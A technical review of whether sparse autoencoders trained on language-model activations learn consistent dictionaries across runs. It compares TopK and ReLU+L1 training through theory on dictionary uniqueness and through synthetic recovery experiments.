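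The threshold has no useful gradient on a single input, because moving it slightly usually changes nothing. But averaged over many inputs, raising the threshold switches the latent off on a few more of them, which makes reconstruction slightly worse and lowers the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect with a straight-through estimator, which uses inputs whose pre-activations lie very close to the threshold. The penalty trains only the thresholds, while the encoder and decoder weights learn only from reconstruction. They note that TopK also trains these weights only on reconstruction.

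Nested designs require parts of the SAE to work on their own. HierarchicalTopK, from *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), trains a single dictionary to give a good reconstruction from only the *k* largest coefficients, for every *k* from 1 to a maximum *K*. Like TopK, it limits how many latents fire, but it trains with many limits at once.

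Matryoshka SAEs, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced, divide up the dictionary itself. They take a series of sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … and require the first *m*₁ latents to reconstruct the input alone, then the first *m*₂, up to the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left\|\mathbf{x} - \left(W^{\text{dec}}_{1:m}\,\mathbf{z}_{1:m} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\right)\right\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

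*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines the nested loss with BatchTopK. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, and the nested loss pushes early latents to be broadly useful. With fixed group sizes, latents in different groups are no longer interchangeable. A four-latent SAE split into two groups of two has 4 equivalent orderings, compared with 24 for an ordinary four-latent SAE. Fewer orderings don't by themselves make runs agree on directions, since matching latents across runs already ignores order. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the hierarchy doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs.

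### A two-dimensional illustration

As a hypothetical example, suppose the data contain two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose strengths are never negative. Every input then lies in the positive quadrant of the plane. One SAE has learned the true features as its two atoms. Another has learned a wider pair, (0.966, −0.259) and (−0.259, 0.966), with each atom tilted outward by 15 degrees.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly with two non-negative coefficients. For example, the wide pair rebuilds (1, 0) with coefficients of about 1.115 and 0.299, because the second atom cancels the downward part of the first. The loss of a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 is therefore zero for both pairs, and for every outward tilt between zero and 45 degrees. Since the loss does not favour the true features, the dictionary a run learns depends on its initialization.

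The sums of the coefficients do differ. The table gives the sum each dictionary needs for an exact reconstruction, and the sum for a single latent on the diagonal, (0.707, 0.707).

| Input | True pair | Wide pair | One diagonal latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.414 | not possible |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2.828 | 1.414 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 5.657 | not possible |

The L1 penalty is always 41% larger for the wide pair than for the true pair, so even a small penalty weight gives the true pair a lower loss and removes the ambiguity between them.

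A 15-degree tilt is harmless by most measures, since the wide atoms still have a cosine similarity of 0.966 to the true ones. In two dimensions, this kind of tilting can't reduce the similarity between two runs' matched atoms below about 0.71, but in three dimensions the similarity can be much lower. One run could reconstruct (1, 0, 0) by adding the atoms (0.5, 0.866, 0) and (0.5, −0.866, 0), each with a coefficient of 1. Another run could add (0.5, 0, 0.866) and (0.5, 0, −0.866). Both reconstructions are exact, but any atom from one run has a similarity of 0.25 to any atom from the other.

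*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves a general version of this. If the inputs vary along a single direction in a space of at least three dimensions, and *k* is at least 2, then infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly. Two such SAEs can have active atoms that are arbitrarily close to perpendicular. The paper also proves that the coefficients in an exact reconstruction sum to at least the input's length, and that the sum equals this length only if every active atom points along the input. In the three-dimensional example, the coefficients of each tilted pair sum to 2, while a single atom at (1, 0, 0) has a coefficient of 1, so L1 again favours the aligned solution.

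A smaller *k* can also remove the ambiguity. With *k* = 1, only one atom fires, so a wide atom's partner can't cancel the unwanted part. The wide atom's best reconstruction of (1, 0) has an error of 0.067, while the true atom's has none. If the features never occur together, only the true pair has zero loss at *k* = 1.

If the two features sometimes occur together, *k* = 1 is too small. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are (1, 1) and the rest are split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A dictionary of the two true features has an average loss of 0.100, because one latent can rebuild only half of (1, 1). The loss falls to 0.079 if one atom stays in place and the other tilts about 12 degrees towards it. Either atom can tilt, so two runs may learn different dictionaries, and neither finds both true features exactly.

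An L1 penalty can also favor the wrong features. The input (1, 1) has a penalty of 2 with the true pair but only 1.414 with the diagonal latent. If the SAE has a spare third latent, adding the diagonal to the true pair lowers the penalty for every input that contains both features. For example, the penalty for (3, 1) drops from 4 to 3.414. This holds even if the two features occur independently. Two ReLU+L1 runs could therefore both learn the diagonal latent and match perfectly, even though it isn't one of the features that generated the data. A TopK SAE with *k* = 2 gains nothing from the diagonal latent, because the true pair already reconstructs every input.

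### Predictions for experiments

At the same L0, ReLU+L1 SAEs should be more stable than TopK SAEs when *k* is larger than the number of latents the inputs need. The extra latents let different TopK runs reconstruct the same activations in different ways, and TopK has no penalty on larger coefficients, as L1 does, to favor one way over another.

Song and colleagues predict that TopK can be highly stable. They argue that an SAE's dictionary is unique up to order and scale if the SAE reconstructs its inputs perfectly with exactly *k* latents, the data are varied enough, and no input has two different *k*-sparse decompositions. This argument applies only when *k* is small enough to leave one decomposition, so it doesn't cover the two-dimensional example, where the SAE has only two latents and may use both. On synthetic data, TopK should therefore be most stable when *k* matches the true number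 of active features, and its advantage should disappear when *k* is too large.

Lowering *k* should make TopK SAEs more stable, at least until *k* falls below the number of features present. Bal's toy experiment fits this, although it measured the recovery of known features, not agreement between runs. The toy model represented 22 features in 8 dimensions, and the SAEs had 128 latents. Lowering *k* from 13 to 4 raised the share of features with a closely matching atom from 11% to 100%. In the L1 SAEs, raising λ lowered L0 from about 15 to 4 and raised the share from 15% to 77%. Sparsity made more difference here than the choice of rule, so we would learn little about either rule by comparing L1 and TopK at different values of L0.

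BatchTopK and JumpReLU should behave much like TopK, because neither penalises the size of coefficients. HierarchicalTopK should be more stable, because its dictionary must also work at small *k*. Adding a penalty on coefficient size should help designs that lack one, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found with Gated SAEs.

If L1 produces merged features, SAEs trained with it should match each other more closely than they match the true features. On synthetic data where features often occur together, PW-MCC would then be high and GT-MCC lower. In a language model the true features are unknown, and no measure of stability could distinguish merged features from correctly recovered ones.

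## When does theory guarantee that two runs find the same dictionary?

Theory guarantees that two runs find the same dictionary only in an idealized case. Song and colleagues relied on this case to predict that TopK SAEs can be highly stable. Their argument is flawed because an ordinary SAE encoder can't meet all the required conditions at once when latents outnumber dimensions and *k* is at least 2.

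### Spark and unique codes

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, meaning a set in which one atom is a weighted sum of the others. In the four-latent example, the spark is 3 because no two atoms lie along the same line, but any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

A code is a list of coefficients, and it is *k*-sparse if at most *k* of them are nonzero. If the spark is greater than 2*k*, no vector has two different *k*-sparse codes. If two such codes decoded to the same vector, their difference would decode to zero and have at most 2*k* nonzero entries. The atoms at those entries would then be linearly dependent, but a spark greater than 2*k* rules out any dependent set of 2*k* or fewer atoms.

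The four-latent dictionary fails this condition for *k* = 2, which is why (2.2, 1.6) had two exact decompositions. The difference between their codes, (−1.2, 2, −1.6, 0), decodes to zero.

In *d* dimensions, any *d* + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most *d* + 1 and *k* can be at most *d*/2. A random dictionary has the maximum spark with probability one. In 768 dimensions that is 769, far above the 2*k* = 128 it must exceed for *k* = 64.

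But spark depends only on which atoms are exactly linearly dependent. Two identical atoms reduce it to 2, while two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99 don't affect it. Replacing one of these near-copies with the other, at a coefficient of 1, changes the reconstruction by only 0.14, so a little noise could hide which one was active. Restricted isometry is a stricter condition that rules out such near-copies by requiring decoding to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code.

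### The uniqueness theorem

Spark settles the codes when the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn the dictionary too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved the theorem that Song and colleagues adapt. Take a dictionary of *F* atoms with a spark greater than 2*k*. There is a set of

$$N = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

If a dictionary of *F* atoms satisfies the spark condition, there is a set of *N* *k*-sparse codes for which any other dictionary of *F* atoms that also reproduces all *N* decoded vectors from *k*-sparse codes is the same up to order and scale. This theorem doesn't require the other dictionary to satisfy the spark condition, although Song and colleagues' version does.

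For example, suppose *k* = 2, so each input combines two atoms. Inputs that combine atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that combine atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. A second dictionary that also uses two atoms at a time needs a pair of atoms for each plane. The two planes intersect along the line through atom 1, and comparing all such planes shows that the second dictionary must also have an atom along that line.

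The sample size is large because the rival dictionary might use different pairs of atoms for inputs in the same plane. In general, there are $\binom{F}{k}$ combinations of *k* atoms. If each original combination has $k\binom{F}{k}$ inputs, at least *k* of them must share a combination in the rival dictionary, which is enough to determine the plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The formula contains a square because each of the $\binom{F}{k}$ original combinations needs this many inputs.

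To compare two SAEs, we can treat the first run's dictionary as the original and the second's as the rival. Song and colleagues point out that this doesn't require knowing any true features.

Hillar and Sommer also proved that far fewer samples suffice if the coefficients are random. With *k* + 1 random codes for each combination, the dictionary is unique with probability one. The table compares the two sample sizes for Song and colleagues' toy case, which has 16 features in 8 dimensions, and for an SAE of a size common in language-model research.

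| | *F* = 16, *k* = 3 | *F* = 16,384, *k* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of *k* atoms | 560 | about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
| Codes in the original theorem | 940,800 | about 10³⁶³ |
| Codes in the random version | 2,240 | about 10¹⁸² |

The toy experiment used 50,000 samples, well short of 940,800, which is sufficient but not necessary. The samples average 89 per combination, so every combination almost certainly has the four that the random version requires.

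Even the random version of the theorem requires more data than the language-model SAE could be trained on. Song and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens, and no data set could contain every combination. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments with moderate compression seem to need less data than their bounds require, but they leave open how far the bounds can be lowered. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for language models, but it doesn't show that their dictionaries are ambiguous either.

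The combinations must vary somewhat, though. If two features always occur together, their inputs fill a plane, and any two atoms that span the plane can reconstruct those inputs.

### Does TopK training meet the conditions?

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training encourages all of the theorem's conditions to hold. TopK limits each code to *k* active latents, and minimizing the loss pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any *k*-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code.

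The round-trip property implies that the spark is greater than 2*k*. If two codes decoded to the same vector, the encoder could return only one of them, and the round trip would fail for the other.

Song and colleagues derive the property from zero reconstruction error and a condition they call reachability, which requires every *k*-sparse code to be the encoder's output for some training input. Coefficients can take any real value, so there are infinitely many such codes, and no finite data set can produce them all. They acknowledge that diverse data can only approximate reachability.

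A more serious problem is that no one-layer encoder can have the round-trip property when *F* > *d* and *k* ≥ 2. Decoding a code **z** and encoding the result gives the pre-activations

$$M\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}, \qquad M = W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}},$$

where **c** collects the constant offsets. Suppose only latents *i* and *j* are active, with positive coefficients. TopK doesn't change the pre-activations it keeps, so returning the first coefficient correctly requires

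$$M_{ii}z_i + M_{ij}z_j + c_i = z_i.$$

This can hold for all positive *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ only if *M*ᵢᵢ = 1, *M*ᵢⱼ = 0 and *c*ᵢ = 0. If the same requirement holds for every pair, *M* must be the identity matrix, which has rank *F*. But *M* first maps the code into *d* dimensions, so its rank is at most *d*. In the toy case, the encoder would need rank 16 but can have at most 8.

This conflict does not arise when *k* = 1. If all atoms have unit length, no two atoms are parallel, and the encoder rows are copies of the atoms, then whenever a single latent is active with a positive coefficient, it has the largest pre-activation, which equals that coefficient.

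The spark condition can hold even when the round trip fails. For example, sixteen random atoms in eight dimensions have a spark of 9, and *k* = 3 requires only a spark greater than 6. But if the round trip fails, Song and colleagues' reason for expecting TopK training to produce a dictionary that satisfies the condition does not hold.

The same rank limit also prevents a one-layer SAE from perfectly reconstructing data varied enough for the theorem to guarantee a unique dictionary. Suppose the data come from a dictionary with a large enough spark and contain enough combinations. If an SAE of the same width, with no decoder offset, reconstructed them perfectly from *k*-sparse codes, then by the theorem it would have the right atoms and codes. Its encoder would then have to return the exact coefficients for every combination, which is impossible under the rank limit. The theorem therefore can't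 explain TopK's recovery of the toy dictionary (0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU+L1), except as an analogy.

### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) used a similar rank argument in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* to prove that ReLU encoders can't recover every sparse code. An SAE amortises the work of finding coefficients by training one encoder for all inputs instead of solving a separate optimization problem for each. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss in coefficient quality. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return the best sparse code for every activation.

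The proof assumes that a slower method could recover the codes, so the limitation comes from the encoder rather than from missing information. The result is also worst-case, because the encoder must handle every possible *k*-sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it is compatible with older theorems in which an encoder that starts near the true dictionary succeeds on most randomly drawn inputs. The gap could therefore be small in practice, and experiments have to measure it.

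O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders to predict the true coefficients of synthetic data with the same dimensions as Song and colleagues' toy case. The correlation between predicted and true coefficients was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units than for a one-layer encoder. The difference was slightly larger for data with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

They didn't test TopK SAEs, but Choi and colleagues did, on synthetic data with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. They kept each trained dictionary fixed and optimized the coefficients separately for every input. This raised the correlation with the true coefficients from the 0.83 given earlier to 0.98 for the ReLU SAE, and from 0.86 to 0.95 for the TopK SAE. Both designs therefore have the gap that the rank argument predicts.

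Two runs with poor coefficients could still learn the same dictionary, but each atom's gradient depends on the coefficients, so encoder errors can also affect the atoms. When O'Neill and colleagues tested methods that learned both the dictionary and the coefficients, those with stronger inference recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the SAE. Choi and colleagues suspect that encoder errors contribute to disagreement between runs, so they replace the encoder with per-input optimization.

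### Training and real data

The uniqueness theorem compares perfect solutions with each other. Hillar and Sommer leave open whether training reaches one, because dictionary learning is usually non-convex. A run stuck in a poor local minimum doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, even if a perfect solution exists and is unique.

Guarantees for training algorithms need further assumptions. Choi and colleagues cite a result for alternating minimization, which updates the codes and the dictionary in turn. This method can recover both if there is enough data and the starting dictionary is close to the true one, but random initialization does not provide such a start.

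*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) proves that an SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features under the paper's statistical model of the data. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent fires, so the result doesn't cover standard TopK or ReLU+L1 training.

Real activations also don't fit the theorem's assumptions. Some tokens probably need more features than others. If a dictionary has more atoms than the data need, an atom that never fires can point in any direction without changing the reconstruction. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, but SAEs leave part of the variance unexplained. Hillar and Sommer report that dictionary learning still works in experiments with inexact measurements, but their theorem doesn't limit how far apart two dictionaries can be when both leave, say, 20% of the variance unexplained.

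### What theory says about L1

L1 also has uniqueness results, but many of them are local. They show that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the loss, so a distant dictionary might still have an equal or lower loss. *Local Identifiability of ℓ1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2018) proves such a result for complete dictionaries, which have exactly as many atoms as dimensions, whereas SAEs usually have many more atoms than dimensions.

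Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, obtain a global result by fixing the L1 norm of each atom's coefficients and minimizing the determinant of the dictionary matrix. This also works only for complete dictionaries. Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extend the approach to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Among all exact factorizations *X* = *W*_dec *Z* of the data, they minimize an objective equivalent to

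$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(W_{\text{dec}}W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\right) + \sqrt{d}\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{F}\|Z_i\|_1^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where *Z*ᵢ contains atom *i*'s coefficients on all inputs. The determinant measures the volume of the dictionary. It prevents the optimization from stretching atoms to make their coefficients smaller, much as the unit-norm constraint does in an SAE.

The main assumption is a scattering condition, which requires the coefficients to vary in enough different directions. Sun and Huang show that this condition is very likely to hold when the active atoms are chosen uniformly at random and their coefficients are Gaussian. To recover the codes as well as the dictionary, L1 minimization with the true dictionary must also find every sufficiently sparse code.

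These assumptions need far less data than the uniqueness theorem does. Sun and Huang's headline sample size is a constant times (*F*²/*d*) log(*F*²/*d*). For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, that is about 4.5 million times the constant. Their detailed probability bound also depends on sparsity, and with 64 active atoms it becomes informative only at about 150 billion samples, which is still far less than 10¹⁸².

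The result doesn't apply to an ordinary ReLU+L1 SAE, whose loss has no volume term and allows reconstruction error. Sun and Huang's formulation has no encoder, so it avoids the amortisation gap. The optimisation problem is NP-hard, and they know of no algorithm guaranteed to find its global minimum. Language-model features also don't occur in uniformly random combinations, and SAE coefficients are usually non-negative, unlike Gaussian ones.

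### TopK against L1

None of these results establishes whether TopK or L1 gives more stable dictionaries. Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers any method that reconstructs the data exactly from *k*-sparse codes. TopK is closer to that setting because it allows at most *k* active latents, whereas an L1 penalty shrinks coefficients and so leaves some reconstruction error even when every atom is correct. But no theorem here shows that a dictionary becomes more stable as the method gets closer to meeting the conditions.

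The uniqueness theorem is consistent with the earlier prediction that TopK becomes less stable when *k* is too large. If inputs never need as many as *k* atoms, the data don't cover the *k*-atom combinations that the proof uses, so the theorem no longer guarantees a unique dictionary. Experiments are needed to show whether TopK is more stable than L1 at a given *k*.

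## What happens when the true features are known?

In a synthetic experiment, researchers choose a dictionary, generate activation vectors from it, and check whether an SAE recovers it. This lets them measure recovery of the true features (GT-MCC) as well as agreement between runs (PW-MCC). Two studies that compare TopK with ReLU+L1 in this way reach different results. TopK performs much better on a small data set, but on a larger one, which method performs better depends on how evenly the features occur.

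### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

Song and colleagues test their theory on a toy case in which each input combines three of 16 true features with Gaussian coefficients, so about half the coefficients are negative. The SAEs have one latent for each true feature, and the TopK SAE uses the correct *k* of 3. TopK reaches a GT-MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU+L1. Over five seeds, PW-MCC follows GT-MCC during training and ends at a similar level, so the TopK runs match each other about as closely as they match the true features.

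Two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6 after Hungarian matching, so the ReLU+L1 SAE's score means it learned almost nothing about the true features.

Poor tuning could be one reason for the difference. A badly chosen L1 coefficient can ruin a ReLU+L1 SAE, while the TopK SAE was given the correct *k*. Song and colleagues don't report the L1 coefficient used in this comparison or the L0 that the ReLU+L1 SAE reached. They list a single L1 coefficient of 0.1 for later synthetic runs, but tried six values on language-model activations.

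### Too many latents or too few

Song and colleagues next varied the dictionary width, using only TopK SAEs. Each input combined eight true features, *k* was 8, and all features were equally common.

| | Latents | True features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many latents | 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents | 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 80 spare latents, an SAE can represent one true feature with several latents that point in slightly different directions. The data don't determine which features get the extra latents, so this can depend on the random seed. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. In a related run with 160 latents for 40 true features, far more than 40 latents pointed close to a true feature.

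Part of the gap between the GT-MCC of 0.95 and the PW-MCC of 0.77 comes from how the scores are averaged. GT-MCC covers only the best 80 pairs, one for each true feature, while PW-MCC covers all 160 latents. If 80 latents matched across runs at 0.95 and the 80 spare ones at 0.59, PW-MCC would be 0.77. Two runs could therefore agree closely on every true feature and still have a mediocre PW-MCC. This is of little use with a language model, where nobody can tell which latents are spare.

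An SAE with too few latents has to leave features out or blend them. Suppose each run picked 80 of the 800 features at random and learned them perfectly. Two runs would share only about eight features, but GT-MCC would be 1 because every latent would match a true feature. The measured GT-MCC of 0.75 suggests that the latents were mostly blends.

A GT-MCC of 0.75 isn't far above chance. Song and colleagues list a dimension of 20 for a nearly identical experiment, and in 20 dimensions the closest of 800 random directions to a given atom typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.67. Two unrelated dictionaries of 80 atoms would have a PW-MCC of about 0.5. Much of GT-MCC's lead over PW-MCC therefore comes from giving each atom ten times as many candidates to match.

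A further experiment by Song and colleagues supports this reading. They split the 800 features into equal groups and drew all eight features of each input from one group. Increasing the number of groups from 1 to 100 raised PW-MCC from 0.62 to 0.67, while GT-MCC stayed at about 0.74. But with 100 groups, each group has only eight features, so they always occur together. Because their coefficients are Gaussian, the true axes can't be told apart from other axes spanning the same subspace. An SAE therefore can't have recovered the individual features from this data, even though GT-MCC didn't fall.

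### Common features take more than their share

In language, a few features are very common and most are rare. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing 800 features into ten groups of 80. Following Zipf's law, they made the probability of the group at rank *r* proportional to 1/*r*^α. With α = 1, the tenth group is a tenth as common as the first.

They then matched the 80 latents of a trained TopK SAE to the true features and counted how many went to each group. The number *D*ᵢ for a group with probability *p*ᵢ roughly followed

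$$D_i = F\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}},$$

with β of about 1.4. The fits for different values of α ranged from 1.26 to 1.46. A β of 1 would mean that each group gets latents in proportion to its frequency, so anything higher favours the common groups. At α = 1, where the fitted β was 1.34, the most common group supplies 34% of the inputs and gets about 45% of the latents, or 36 of 80. The rarest supplies 3.4% of the inputs and gets one or two latents. The skew was milder when Song and colleagues looked at which groups made each latent fire, so the exponent partly depends on the matching method.

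They conclude that one SAE can have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones. In the ten-group experiment, no group could have too many, because the whole SAE has only as many latents as one group has features. It is possible in a larger experiment, which has 50,000 groups of about eight features each and up to 10,000 latents. If β were 1.4 there too, about 75 latents in a 1,000-latent SAE would go to the most common group. The 20 or so most common groups would have more latents than features, and the rest would have fewer.

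In this larger experiment, latents that fired more often had closer matches in other runs, and the relationship grew stronger as width increased from 80 to 10,000. Selection ambiguity alone would produce the opposite pattern, because the most common features have the most spare latents. The results are consistent only if having too few latents harms stability more than having too many. The PW-MCC scores of 0.60 and 0.77 suggest that it does, although those two experiments also differed in the number of true features.

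### Choosing the wrong *k*

According to the theory, TopK should work best when *k* equals the true number of active features. Song and colleagues tested this with 40 latents and 40 true features in eight dimensions, with eight features active on each input. They trained five SAEs at each even value of *k* from 2 to 16. GT-MCC peaked at *k* = 8, falling sharply at smaller values and slowly at larger ones.

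Their explanation is that a small *k* forces the SAE to merge or ignore some features, while a large *k* lets it represent every feature but leaves room for near-duplicates. They advise researchers who are unsure to set *k* at about 1.2 to 1.5 times their estimate of the true number.

This experiment is a weak basis for that advice. Any eight linearly independent atoms can reconstruct any vector in 8 dimensions exactly, so sparse reconstruction can't identify the true dictionary. The uniqueness theorem would require at most four active features here. The sweep also measured only recovery, while Song and colleagues recommend choosing *k* by tracking PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs.

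### A larger test

Choi and colleagues work in 768 dimensions, as in Pythia-160M. Their data sets have 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288 true features, of which about 60 are active on an average input. Active coefficients are always positive and average about 1. Each SAE has as many latents as its data set has true features. They train each SAE configuration with three seeds, making five passes over a million inputs each time.

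They also vary how unevenly the features occur, using a Zipf exponent of 0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. An exponent of 0 makes all features equally common. The table shows the average cosine similarity between learned atoms and the true atoms they are matched to, which is close to GT-MCC. The first number in each cell is for ReLU+L1 and the second is for TopK.

| True features | Exponent 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
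| 3,072 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.37 / 0.70 | 0.16 / 0.55 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.45 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 / 0.18 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.36 |

When features are equally common, ReLU+L1 ties with TopK on the smallest dictionary and beats it on all the others. The largest gap is at 9,216 features, where ReLU+L1 finds most directions fairly well and TopK is close to chance. With an exponent of 0.7 or 1, TopK wins at every size.

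Agreement between seeds follows the same pattern. For 9,216 equally common features, two ReLU+L1 runs have an average similarity of 0.62, while two TopK runs have 0.15, about the same as two random dictionaries. With an exponent of 1, TopK runs are more similar than ReLU+L1 runs, at 0.43 compared with 0.20.

BatchTopK stays fairly close to TopK throughout. On equally common features, it scores 0.98, 0.76, 0.22 and 0.17 as the dictionary grows. This fits the earlier prediction that the two would behave alike.

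Choi and colleagues' own encoder-free method scores at least 0.94 in all 16 settings, so the true features can be recovered from these inputs. Most of these failures therefore come from how the SAEs encode or train.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost everything except that the number of latents equals the number of true features.

| | Song and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
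|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 8 | 768 |
| True features | 16 | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Active on one input | 3 | about 60 |
| Coefficients | Gaussian, either sign | log-normal, always positive |
| Inputs | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Choice of *k* | the true value | best of 60, 90 and 120 |
| Choice of L1 coefficient | not described | set separately for each data set |

Scale explains part of the disagreement. As Choi and colleagues add equally common features, TopK deteriorates faster than ReLU+L1, so a small test could easily miss TopK's weakness. But scale doesn't explain why ReLU+L1 fails in Song and colleagues' small test, which has only twice as many features as dimensions. ReLU+L1 does very well in Choi and colleagues' data with four times as many.

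The sign of the coefficients better explains that failure. A ReLU latent can add its atom but not subtract it, so a feature whose coefficient can be positive or negative needs two latents with opposite atoms. Sixteen such features need 32 latents, and the ReLU+L1 SAE had only 16.

TopK may not have had this limitation. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof picks the *k* pre-activations with the largest absolute values and keeps their signs, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. If the SAEs they trained worked the same way, the data suited TopK, but ReLU+L1 could not represent them properly at that width. TopK's GT-MCC of 0.97 would also be hard to explain if its coefficients couldn't be negative.

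Choi and colleagues' data give some support from the opposite case, in which features are always positive. They tested iSAE, a TopK variant that selects by absolute size and keeps signs. When the features were equally common, iSAE scored 0.86 on the smallest dictionary and 0.19 on the next smallest, compared with 0.98 and 0.81 for ordinary TopK. However, iSAE also has an extra loss term that constrains the decoder, so its handling of signs may not fully explain the lower scores. Rerunning Song and colleagues' test with positive coefficients would take little work and be a much more direct check.

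Tuning matters differently in the two studies. Choi and colleagues report the *k* that performed best for the TopK SAE, but they chose the L1 coefficient for the ReLU+L1 SAE to reach comparable sparsity, and that value may not recover the most features. The sparsity match was also loose. With 9,216 features and an exponent of 1, the ReLU+L1 SAE had an L0 of about 126 and the TopK SAE had 60. If this procedure favoured either design, it was probably TopK, which makes the ReLU+L1 lead on evenly distributed features more convincing and the TopK lead on skewed ones less so.

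Another reason to be careful with the skewed results is that the ReLU+L1 SAEs failed as autoencoders at an exponent of 1. Their explained variance was negative at every dictionary size, between −0.07 and −0.38, so always returning the mean activation would have been more accurate. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence of what a well-trained ReLU+L1 SAE would learn from such data.

Feature frequencies are also severely skewed in this setting. With 3,072 features, the probability formula implies that the six most common appear in every input and the rarest in about 0.2% of inputs. An L1 penalty rewards merging features that usually occur together, as the earlier example of the diagonal latent showed. Merging could explain problems with the common features, but probably not low similarity across thousands of atoms.

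At an exponent of 0.7, the ReLU+L1 SAEs still explained some variance, but TopK did better at all four sizes. With 3,072 features, TopK had an explained variance of 0.69 and a recovery of 0.89, compared with 0.57 and 0.70 for ReLU+L1. This is the better evidence that TopK works well when frequencies are uneven.

Training length could matter too. Choi and colleagues trained for five passes over a million inputs in batches of 128, or about 39,000 steps, to make undertraining less likely. Song and colleagues' later synthetic runs used 20,000 steps with batches of 4,096 drawn from 100,000 examples, which is about 800 passes. A TopK latent learns from the reconstruction loss only on inputs where its activation is among the top *k*, so a large TopK dictionary might need longer training. Nobody has shown that TopK's collapse at 9,216 features would still happen in a much longer run.

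The sign of the coefficients and poor L1 tuning are the most likely reasons for the 0.63 in the small test. Neither would explain why the order changes within Choi and colleagues' data, where the coefficients are always positive and only the feature frequencies change across a row of the table. Uneven frequencies seem to matter there, either directly or by making a good L1 coefficient harder to find.

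### TopK and L1 at the same sparsity

The features in Bal's toy experiment never have negative strengths, so if TopK does better there, the sign problem can't be the reason. A feature counts as recovered if at least one atom has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with it.

| L0, ReLU+L1 | Recovered | L0, TopK | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 15% | 12.9 | 11% |
| 10.7 | 23% | 9.0 | 23% |
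| 7.9 | 27% | 6.0 | 53% |
| 4.4 | 77% | 4.0 | 100% |

TopK recovers clearly more of the true features only when few latents are active. At an L0 of 9 or more, the two rules recover about the same share of them, even though TopK's reconstruction error is five to ten times lower.

Even the smallest L0 in this comparison is larger than the average number of features in an input. Each of the toy model's 32 input features is present 5% of the time, so an average input contains about 1.6 features, including those the model doesn't represent. From the two-dimensional example, we would expect ReLU+L1 to do better than TopK when *k* is this large, but Bal's results don't support that prediction. The two rules tie at high L0, and TopK does better at an L0 of 4, more than twice the average number of features. The test has only three seeds and four settings for each rule, and it measures recovery, so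 it doesn't settle which rule gives more stable features.

Bal's results also qualify the advice to choose a slightly large *k*. Raising *k* from 4 to 6 cut recovery from 100% to 53%. Bal's SAE had almost six times as many latents as represented features, whereas Song and colleagues' sweep had one latent per feature. Raising *k* too far may do more damage when the SAE has many spare latents that can become active.

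### Benchmarks with correlated features

Independent features are easier to separate than those of a language model, which are often related. For example, a feature for golden retrievers should be present only when a feature for dogs is. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard data set with such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active on an average input. Of these 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Further correlations link features outside this hierarchy, and feature frequencies follow a Zipf law with an exponent of 0.5.

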